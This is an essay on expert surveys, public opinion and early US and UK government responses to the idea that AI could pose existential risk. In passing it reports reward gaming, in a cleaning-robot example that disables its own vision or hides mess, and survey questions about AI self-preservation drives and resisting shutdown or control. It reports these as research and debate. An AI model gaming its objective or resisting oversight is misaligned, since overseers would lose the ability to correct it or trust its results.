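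Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions, or to read nothing. One group read only about catastrophic risks, another only about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another only about benefits. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants in the February experiment then rated what AI was capable of causing. Those in the May experiment instead rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be, and those in June gave all three ratings.

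The table shows the effect of the catastrophic headlines compared with no headlines. A dagger marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the large number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough for chance alone to produce three or four false positives at the usual threshold.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
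| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28† | – | +0.25† |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18† | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Headlines warning of AI catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect was small, and weaker when people used a ten-point scale, but ratings should not have risen at all if readers had dismissed the warnings as science fiction.

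There was little sign that reading about AI catastrophe distracted people from immediate harms. In the May experiment, people who had read about catastrophe expected immediate harms to have less impact, but the difference narrowly missed significance after adjustment. It disappeared in the larger June experiment. Other ratings of immediate harm either rose or stayed the same. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms.

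People rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, about the same as the impact of immediate ones. This is puzzling because anyone who imagined the end of humanity should have rated it far worse than misinformation or lost jobs. Perhaps many people had already scored bias and unemployment so high that there was little room above them, or perhaps they had not really pictured extinction.

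Hoes and Gilardi asked people about their concern right after showing them a few headlines, so they could not measure the effect of years of coverage. Respondents could also report high concern about every risk at once. Editors and legislators have limited time, so a hearing on superintelligence could still replace one on biased software even if the public cared about both.

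## How far do computer scientists disagree, and does the public notice?

Computer scientists disagree widely about when AGI will arrive and how likely it is to end in catastrophe, but most of those who answer surveys think the risk deserves attention now. Eden complained of a false impression that experts disagree about whether the subject matters at all, and the surveys mostly support him on that narrow point. It is harder to tell whether the public has this impression, because the best-known poll questions about AI and extinction measure people's own opinions, not their estimates of what experts think.

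### When AGI will come

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. The group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 of them (15 per cent) replied.

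The surveyed researchers' forecasts depended heavily on the wording of the question. Some were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047, thirteen years sooner than in the 2022 survey. Others were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year gap, though they thought that considering particular jobs first, such as surgeon, might have changed respondents' expectations.

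The estimates even depended on how researchers were asked to answer. Those asked for the year when the first kind of machine would have a 50 per cent chance of existing put it 17 years away. Those asked for the probability that it would exist by certain fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. A newspaper could accurately quote almost any date in the next century from this survey.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a more recent forecast, made in April and May 2026 by the institute's regular panel of AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert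 gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it would, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065.

This doesn't mean that experts have become more sceptical since 2023, because the panel, the definition and the question all differ. The institute asked when most of its panellists would agree that AGI exists, so the answers are predictions about opinions as well as machines. Readers of *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the post that launched the panel, objected when the institute treated the answer to a similar question as a plain probability. The institute then changed its report to say that the average expert thought 23 per cent of panellists would consider a "rapid" scenario the closest match to the world of 2030.

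Two other survey results may be compatible, although they sound contradictory. In a survey for a 2025 report on the future of AI research by AAAI, the field's main American association, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The association had invited its whole community and received 475 responses, about a fifth of them from students. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger survey from 2024, in which 51 per cent of AI researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24 per cent disagreed. Someone can believe both that AGI is inevitable and that it will take more than scaling up current approaches. O'Donovan's team also didn't define AGI, so respondents may have had quite different machines in mind.

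Researchers have sometimes expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. In 2023 they expected it to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. On a similar question in 2025, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of experts gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI itself, so there is no good way to tell which experts to trust about it.

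### How likely a catastrophe is

The same answers to one question in the 2023 survey can produce very different news stories. AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that machines would eventually be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the worst outcome, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the median and mean of 2,704 answers, and Grace and colleagues add the share of respondents who gave it 10 per cent or more.

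| Statistic | Result | Headline it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | Typical AI researcher sees a one-in-twenty chance of disaster |
| Mean | 9% | AI researchers put the chance of disaster at nearly one in ten |
| Share answering 10% or more | 38% | Over a third of AI researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of disaster |

An invented example shows how all three can be true. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15 and 42 per cent. The median, or middle answer, is 5 per cent. The mean is 9 per cent because the one answer of 42 per cent pulls it up. Four of the ten, or 40 per cent, answered 10 per cent or more. The real answers had a similar shape, with about one researcher in ten giving at least 25 per cent.

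An editor could have written a cheerful story from the same question, since 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, so sorting researchers into optimists and "doomers" exaggerates how far apart they are. All the headlines also omit the assumption that the machines get built.

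AI Impacts also asked directly about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One group of researchers estimated the chance that AI advances would cause this, giving a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16 per cent. Another group estimated the chance that it would happen because people could not control AI, giving a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 19 per cent. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because losing control is only one way in which AI could cause the disaster. Researchers given a specific cause apparently found the disaster easier to imagine, much like the Cold War analysts who judged a more detailed crisis more probable.

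Some researchers objected to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part after reading them. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he argued that asking about extinction this way promotes the idea that AI threatens to cause it.

Katja Grace, who led the survey, has answered the related charge that most of those who took part were already worried about AI. She writes in *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was also 5 per cent among people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that the result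 did not come from people who were already worried.

It doesn't fully answer Dietterich's objection, because a question can influence the answers of people who have never thought about the subject. In another study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events for comparison. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but some of them may have written 5 per cent to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

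In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI is to directly cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow until 2030 and at 10 per cent if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. Two experts may therefore agree about how dangerous a given AI system would be but disagree about the overall risk because they expect AI to progress at different speeds.

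### Whether the risk deserves work now

Researchers agree much more on whether to do something. In the 2023 survey, 70 per cent thought society should give AI safety research higher priority than it had, and 8 per cent thought lower. This majority had grown since 2016, mostly before ChatGPT appeared. But AI Impacts defined safety research broadly, including work on making systems easier to interpret, so some respondents who wanted more of it may not have been worried about extinction.

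AI Impacts also showed about 1,300 respondents a summary of the argument about badly specified goals by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell compared the problem to the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, as Wiener had used magical tales in 1960. Despite these comparisons, 86 per cent of the researchers thought the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, and 5 per cent said it was not a real one. But only 31 per cent considered it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI, while 39 per cent thought it equally valuable and 30 per cent less valuable.

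*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports answers that seem harder to reconcile, and they might have come from the same people. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded (about 10 per cent). They rated nine statements, including these eight, in which "AGI" meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

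| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
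| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

If everyone rated both statements, at least 19 per cent of the sample agreed both that AGI is too far away to worry about and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, such as an AI-designed virus. Agreeing that somebody should be concerned also doesn't commit a respondent to doing anything.

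Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who thought of AI as a controllable tool tended to think the risks were overstated and a misbehaving system could be switched off, while others regarded advanced AI as an agent that might resist control. The least worried tended to know least about the arguments. Sixty-three per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field concluded that explaining such concepts should come first, but people may also study the arguments because they are already worried. He recruited some respondents from a safety fellowship, which would strengthen the link between knowledge and worry.

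History also helps explain why many computer scientists don't know these arguments. According to AAAI, the AI winters taught the field to avoid speculating about the future, and philosophers such as Bostrom took over the task. The AAAI panel thought willingness to speculate had long divided people worried about AI's future from those worried about its present harms. Some of the apparent disagreement over existential risk may therefore be about what a respectable scientist should discuss.

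O'Donovan and colleagues let researchers name their own worries and got a very different impression. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. They gave the response rate as 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The responses they analysed were about 4 per cent of the invitations. Asked for their biggest worry about AI, only 3.4 per cent of those who answered named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

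O'Donovan and colleagues presented the 3 per cent as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives. It is a fair answer to the claim that most AI researchers are very worried about extinction. But a researcher who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance can still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. The coders also used about fifty categories, so no worry could score very high. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 per cent) separately, and adding these to existential risk gives up to 8.4 per cent, almost the share that named misinformation.

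Some of the researchers mentioned science fiction themselves. One worried about people using much more "stupid" AI for their own benefit, rather than about a rogue superintelligence like HAL or Skynet. Another complained that people treat AI as evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". O'Donovan's team chose these answers to illustrate its categories and did not count how many respondents mentioned fiction.

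Researchers who agree that the risk deserves work can still disagree about what governments should do. In the 2023 survey, 35 per cent of researchers said they would be most optimistic about humanity's future if AI progress slowed down, 38 per cent if it sped up and 27 per cent if it kept its current speed. Specialists agree more about particular precautions. *New Survey*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports broad support for many of 50 proposed practices for companies trying to build AGI. GovAI approached 92 experts and 51 replied, a much higher response rate than in the large surveys, but it had chosen people who already worked on AGI safety and governance or at those companies.

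### Experts compared with the public

Researchers are generally more hopeful about AI than the public. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* compares 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, with 1,100 members of the German public (1,110 in its abstract). Each person rated 15 of 71 short predictions, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". On scales from −100 to +100, the experts' average ratings were 25 for likelihood, 19 for risk and 15 for benefit. The public's were 13, 35 and −5. The experts were still slightly negative overall, at −4, compared with −20 for the public.

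The public and the experts mostly agreed about which developments were more likely. But the public gave higher ratings than the experts did to the predictions that AI will destroy humanity and that people will lose control of it. Philipp Brauner's team at RWTH Aachen University found most of the experts through its own contacts and lists of recent authors, so they may not represent the field. Thierer believes the public is more fearful than experts, while Eden believes the public is too dismissive. The result fits Thierer's belief better, but it doesn't show that films are the reason for the public's fear.

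Experts are more pessimistic than the public about at least one risk. The Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance and the median member of the public 35 per cent. The experts most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Such events are less familiar from films than robot uprisings, which may help explain the gap, but the institute didn't ask people what they had watched.

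### What people think the experts think

None of these comparisons shows whether the public notices how far experts agree, because Brauner's team, YouGov and Rethink Priorities all asked people for their own opinions. A pollster could instead ask people what share of AI researchers want more safety research, and compare the answers with a survey of researchers. The actual figure in 2023 was 70 per cent, so Eden would have found a real misunderstanding if people guessed 30 per cent, but would be wrong if they guessed 80.

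Public debates may make the disagreement among experts look more extreme than it is. Field contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. A broadcaster who invited only these two would leave out the many researchers whose estimates are between 1 and 20 per cent.

When AI Impacts asked 671 AI researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55 per cent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Researchers saw less division within their own field. Only 10 per cent said they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at every task.

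### Telling people that experts agree

If the public thinks experts are more divided than they are, correcting that mistake matters for policy only if people then change their minds about something else. The gateway belief model, which the psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues developed for climate change, predicts that they will. In the model, a message such as "97 per cent of climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change" raises readers' estimates of expert agreement. This makes them more likely to believe that climate change is real and to worry about it, which in turn raises their support for action. Perceived agreement is called the "gateway" because the other changes depend on it.

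The largest international test suggests that telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change corrects their estimates of that consensus much more than it changes their own beliefs. Bojana Većkalov and her colleagues reported the experiment, which involved 10,527 people in 27 countries, in Nature Human Behaviour in 2024. Reading about the consensus reduced misperceptions of it by 0.47 standard deviations. This means that a random person who read the message would have a more accurate estimate than a random person who hadn't about 63 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect. Beliefs about climate change moved by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, or about 52 to 53 per cent on the same measure. The message did not directly increase support for public action.

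Effects might be larger for AI, because many people in the climate experiment had already heard the message, and it worked better on those who hadn't. But they might also be smaller, because the climate message was about near-unanimous agreement, and experts are more divided on AI.

The model has been tested on AI at least once. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (Science Communication, February 2026) describes two preregistered experiments in which consensus messages increased support for AI. This suggests that expert agreement can influence opinion about AI as well as climate. But the messages concerned socially good uses of AI, so the experiments tested reassurance rather than warnings. They don't show whether telling people about expert concern would increase support for regulation or overcome a feeling that the danger exists only in films.

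### Can such a message be honest?

An honest message about AI needs to name the question on which experts agree. "Most AI researchers surveyed in 2023 wanted safety research to have higher priority" is accurate. "Experts agree that AI could wipe out humanity" is misleading, because "could" covers both a researcher who puts the chance at one in a thousand and one who puts it at one in two. "A majority of AI researchers see at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome" matches the 2023 survey, in which 58 per cent said so, but this was a narrow majority answering a disputed question, on the assumption that the machines exist. In each of the surveys behind these figures, at least five in six of the people contacted did not respond.

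An accurate message might even backfire. If people already believe that 90 per cent of AI researchers favour more safety work, telling them the true figure is 70 per cent should make them less concerned, according to the gateway model. Campaigners therefore need to know what people believe before deciding what to correct.

Grace suggests a more modest use of the surveys, which is to show that some people who work in AI do worry about existential risk. The surveys show this even if the researchers' percentages are poor forecasts. People have often assumed that nobody in the field worries, which would be a good reason for the public to relax. Correcting that assumption doesn't require claiming a consensus, and it addresses the best-supported part of Eden's complaint. Honest reporting of the remaining disagreement also need not reassure anyone. A patient whose doctors disagree about whether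 a lump is dangerous doesn't usually conclude that it can be ignored, though people who want to avoid regulation may present the disagreement about AI as a reason to ignore the risk.

Baum's 2018 paper on misinformation about superintelligence proposed a wider campaign, based largely on experience with climate change. He thought it better to prevent false claims from spreading than to correct them later, because people often keep relying on a claim after learning that it is wrong. For prevention, he suggested educating prominent people who speak about superintelligence, damaging the reputations of those who spread misinformation, organising against institutions that promote it, directing the media towards constructive debates, and possibly using the law. For correction, he suggested building expert consensus and making the public aware of it, addressing people's motives for believing false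 claims, warning people in advance about misleading arguments, and explaining why a claim is wrong instead of only saying that it is.

Explaining errors and warning people about misleading arguments would be useful even while experts are divided. Damaging the reputations of people who spread misinformation, or using the law against them, is much riskier, because somebody has to decide what counts as misinformation. The claim that no AI researcher is worried is false, and anyone can check it. But 43 per cent of Field's respondents thought catastrophic risks were overstated, and campaigners who treated this opinion as misinformation would be punishing one side of a scientific dispute. Baum's proposal to build consensus before announcing it is more promising. Many of Field's respondents had barely heard of the central arguments, so discussion might resolve some of their disagreements, but it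 won't resolve all of them, since LeCun knows the arguments well and still rejects them.

### International assessments

A panel of experts can report disagreement more fully than a survey because it can explain the reasons. The model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which rates both the strength of the evidence and the degree of agreement behind its main findings. The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain. Its first full edition, in January 2025, reported broad agreement that existing AI was not capable enough for people to lose control of it. It also reported that experts disagreed about the following several years, with some considering loss of control implausible, some likely, and some fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

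This is more informative than "experts disagree", because a minister can see that people in the last group want work on the problem even though they don't expect a disaster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites sources with different outlooks, including Field's survey, a RAND study of extinction risk and a critical analysis of how talk of existential risk contributes to AI hype. Readers may still suspect a slant, because Bengio is one of the best-known scientists warning about AI.

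In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a body with broader international backing, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Its job is to summarise existing research every year in a way that informs policy without telling governments what to do. This design should make the panel harder to dismiss as the project of one country or one school of thought. But the Assembly confined it to non-military AI, so it can't assess autonomous weapons.

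## How did governments treat the subject before 2023?

Before 2023, the American and British governments discussed superintelligence but did little about it. Officials and legislators usually gave it a few pages, decided it was remote, and moved on to jobs, privacy, biased software and economic growth. They often mentioned science fiction, but they would probably have reached the same conclusion without it, given the weakness of AI at the time, the advice of AI researchers and the hope of economic gain.

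### What AI researchers advised

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of AAAI, set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. The panel met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009, and its chairs published an interim report that August. One group of panellists discussed the fears popularised by science fiction. The panel mostly doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion or that people would lose control of intelligent machines on a large scale. The group suggested explaining to the public why scientists were not worried, but the panellists also wanted more research on how to understand and check the behaviour of complex systems.

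They had good reason to think such machines were far off. In 2011, two years after the panel met, the best program in a popular image-recognition contest still got 26 per cent of the pictures wrong, while people got about 5 per cent wrong. By 2015 the best program's error rate had fallen to 3.5 per cent, so advice from 2009 was already becoming outdated when the White House took up the subject. These figures come from a White House report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

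Horvitz went on to start the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford University. Its first report appeared in September 2016, written by a panel that included the roboticist Rodney Brooks. The panel found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humanity, because nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own or seemed likely to do so soon. The panel explicitly contrasted its findings with the movies, which made the point more vivid, but its argument didn't depend on the comparison. The panel looked only as far as 2030, so it had not been asked about the more distant dangers that worried Bostrom.

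ITIF's "Luddite" award to "alarmists" early in 2016 was a much cruder attempt to influence the debate, and it is hard to find any effect on policy. ITIF said that science-fiction scenarios were eroding support for research, but federal support seems to have been growing. Spending on unclassified AI research was about $1.1 billion in 2015 and was heading for $1.2 billion in 2016, and the White House report argued for more.

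### "Little impact on current policy"

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the American government, published its report in October 2016, after five public workshops and a request for comments that drew 161 responses. The council described the intelligence explosion much as Good had. It warned that if machines became too clever for people to understand or control, humans might be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". It added that this had long been a subject of science fiction, and that some influential industry leaders had recently drawn attention to it. The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

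The council gave several reasons. Private-sector experts agreed that AGI was at least decades away, and the council's covering letter called it very unlikely within twenty years. Past predictions about AI had also often been too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took forty years. The council also argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It thought the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to work on existing security, privacy and safety problems while funding research on more advanced systems and how to manage them.

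The council's argument would have been the same without its sentence about science-fiction stories.

However, the council was more confident about the timing than its evidence allowed. It cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2040, then only 24 years away. That is hard to reconcile with calling it "very unlikely" within 20 years. The council also cited a review finding that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips.

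The claim that the same policies would work in either case is true of some of them. Research on making household robots safe, for example, is useful whatever happens later. But the council also wanted more federal money for AI research in general, because faster progress would help the economy. Jason Furman, the president's chief economic adviser, had said his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. Someone who took the danger of losing control of AI seriously might want safety research to get well ahead before the government paid for faster progress. The council's economic aims may have made this conflict easier to miss.

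### What the White House still recommended

The council recommended that its own subcommittee on AI watch for milestones toward AGI and report on them regularly to senior members of the administration. It also recommended that the government monitor progress in other countries and that companies warn the government if important milestones were likely soon. The council foresaw that this would become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive.

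At the workshops, officials had asked researchers how the government could tell that AGI was approaching. Some suggested looking for a single system that could handle a much wider range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot able to do all the ordinary housework a person can. Others suggested watching for one method that could replace several specialised ones. The technical challenge mentioned most often was transfer learning, in which a machine applies what it has learned from one task to another. The council gave the example of a program that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. Chatbots now do all of these things, so it was a sensible milestone. But the administration had only three months left in office when it published the plan.

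The council also described the argument about badly specified goals, without referring to killer robots. It quoted at length from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic and spoke at one of the workshops. In the paper's example, designers reward a cleaning robot for seeing no mess. The robot might switch off its own vision or cover the mess with something it can't see through. It might also knock over a vase to clean faster. The council also called it a common misconception that complex algorithms always do what their designers choose. Wiener had made the same complaint in 1960, and Samuel had disagreed. The council recommended that AI and safety professionals work together to build a mature field of AI safety engineering, like those for aircraft and bridges.

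Even people who were very worried about superintelligence welcomed the report. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*.

### Who compared the warnings to fiction?

MIRI also reproduced passages from some of the responses to the White House's request for comments. Of these respondents, Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think-tank, came closest to dismissing the risk purely as science fiction. He thought talk of doomsday belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs", not in policymaking. But he also argued that nobody had been able to quantify the risk, and he quoted with approval a Future of Life Institute statement in favour of AI safety research.

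The AI group of the ACM, a society for computing professionals, complained that the media relied on science-fiction scenarios and the opinions of celebrities who were not experts. It said that parts of the public had come to fear superhuman machines that were decades away and might never exist. The US Chamber of Commerce didn't mention films in the passage MIRI quoted, but argued that fears of rogue AI assume a machine with a will and consciousness of its own. The published argument doesn't assume either, although Skynet, the AI in the Terminator films, has both.

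AAAI told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. It still wanted the government to fund AI safety research and to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in areas where people could no longer monitor them. A Boeing engineer was more alarmed than the professional bodies and wrote that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". MIRI picked these passages because they dealt with safety or the long term, so they aren't evidence of how often people compared the warnings to fiction. But they show that the main professional bodies were advising the White House not to worry much about superintelligence, which is a simpler explanation of the White House's conclusion than embarrassment about the Terminator.

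President Barack Obama took a similar view. In an interview with *Wired* that month, quoted by the World Economic Forum (2016), he said that most people worried about machines taking their jobs, not about the singularity. In another part, which MIRI quotes, he said that he and his colleagues had all talked to people like Elon Musk who were concerned about superintelligence. He thought it prudent to decide on benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". If it was three or five decades away, he expected later generations to see it coming and work out what to do. He had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. Obama evidently did not find the argument ridiculous, but he thought there was plenty of time.

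The press was more willing to joke. PCMag's article on the report, *White House* (Mlot, 2016), had a headline telling readers not to worry about killer robots and began with what movies have taught us about government-created AI.

### Bill Hibbard's objection

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had published a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, thought the White House had badly underestimated AI. The council had written that many people compared AI's promise to the effects of mobile computing. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, replied that it should be compared to the appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He said AI would produce nothing like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He expected it to do every job better and more cheaply than people, and thought the richest would buy the most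 powerful artificial brains and exclude everyone else from the important decisions.

Hibbard suspected that the officials knowingly underestimated AI to avoid alarming the public, but he offered no evidence. If he was right, they feared that people would take the warnings too seriously, which is the reverse of Eden's complaint.

Hibbard's policy proposals are a better challenge to the report's position that the same policies would work whether or not he was right about the future of AI. The council wanted more transparency from certain state and local systems that the federal government paid for. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system, and he wanted the government to search for powerful systems as it searches for nuclear and biological weapons. That policy would be very expensive and intrusive, and it is much easier to defend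 if he was right than if AI was going to be no more important than the mobile phone.

The next administration, under Trump, put even more emphasis on growth. It described its policies as ways to accelerate AI innovation and keep the United States in the lead. It had an obvious economic motive for encouraging AI, regardless of what its officials thought of science fiction.

### The House of Lords inquiry

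In Britain, a House of Commons committee decided in October 2016 that it was too soon for specific rules on AI, but called for a standing commission to study its implications. The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, then held a longer inquiry. *AI in the UK* (2018), the report by the Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, draws on 223 written submissions and evidence from 57 witnesses. The committee said it had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

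The report's technical reason was that there had been "little to no progress" towards AGI, citing written evidence from one computer scientist, Michael Wooldridge. It therefore used "artificial intelligence" to mean only systems built for particular tasks, unless it said otherwise. This was a reasonable way to keep a very broad inquiry manageable, and few researchers at the time would have disagreed with Wooldridge. However, most of the report's findings about "AI" were therefore not about the kind of machine the warnings described.

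The committee called the picture of AI in popular fiction "light-years away" from reality, and said that non-specialists might be forgiven for imagining a humanoid robot, murderous or not. Many researchers and people connected with AI development told the committee that Hollywood and sensational journalism had made the public too negative about AI. They feared that it would meet the kind of hostility that genetically modified crops had met in the 1990s and 2000s. Witnesses also said that such depictions drew attention away from immediate threats and towards remote ones, including superintelligence, a complaint that Thierer also made four years later.

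The committee's other evidence gave only limited support to these witnesses' claims. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, had found that people were broadly pragmatic about machine learning. People wanted to know who would benefit, whether a person was involved in the decision and what would happen if the machine made a mistake. In a 2017 survey for the society, 89 per cent of people had heard of at least one of eight uses of machine learning, but only 9 per cent had heard the term. People may have known little about how AI worked but not been frightened of it.

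Other witnesses blamed scientists and journalists. Two said that scientists exaggerated what AI could do in order to win research grants. Sarah O'Connor, a Financial Times journalist, said that putting robots or AI in a headline guaranteed twice as many clicks.

The committee devoted its last evidence session, on 19 December 2017, to the stories people tell about AI. The notice for it, UK Parliament's *What do the public need to know about AI?* (2017), lists the questions for discussion. They included whether the AI community was right to worry that scaremongering could damage trust in the technology, but not whether the same stories might make people dismiss a real danger.

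Computer Weekly's *Fourth industrial revolution AI scepticism rife at Lords committee* describes the testimony of three witnesses. The computer scientist Peter McOwan spoke fondly of science fiction, telling the committee, "I'm here because of Star Wars." He said that robots tend to be heroes in Japan, where the Shinto religion allows objects to have souls, and villains in cultures influenced by Judaism and Christianity. The historian David Edgerton was more worried about hype. He called talk of a fourth industrial revolution recycled rhetoric, and quoted a 1963 speech by Harold Wilson that could have passed for a 2017 speech about AI. He reminded the peers that Britain had invested far too much in supersonic flight and atomic energy, and argued that the public had a right and even a duty to reject new techniques.

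The statistician David Spiegelhalter suggested that people dismiss their concerns about a technology once they like using it, as they did with microwave ovens and mobile phones. This could explain public calm about AI without reference to films. He also wanted researchers to correct exaggerated stories themselves instead of leaving it to journalists. In its report, the committee concluded that the government should not interfere with media coverage of AI or try to promote an entirely positive view of it, but should build public confidence and explain the risks.

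Fiction probably had more influence on the Lords committee than on the White House. The committee brought up superintelligence in a chapter on public understanding, as an example of what films made people worry about. Its chapter on reducing risks has headings for legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons, but none for losing control of a very capable system. The White House had given safety and control a separate heading. Having classed superintelligence as a public misunderstanding, the committee had less reason to examine it as a risk.

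But the Lords committee had other reasons to concentrate on the near future, and would probably have done so even without films like *The Terminator*. It thought AGI was a long way off, and it wanted Britain to profit from AI. It recommended a fund to help small AI companies grow and more visas for skilled workers, and it thought AI-specific regulation was not yet appropriate. Parliament's announcement, *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), emphasised the "major boost to the economy" that AI could bring.

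### The debate of November 2018

The government replied to the report in June 2018, and the Lords debated it on 19 November. Hansard (2018), the official record of debates, shows that 22 people spoke. Only one, Lord Suri, directly blamed films for public mistrust. He said that popular culture had not helped, and that AI gets out of control and surpasses its creators in films from *The Terminator* to the *Avengers* series. He said that these portrayals, combined with the military ambitions of Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, had fixed a mistrust of AI in the public mind. He hoped the report would help to create a more positive image.

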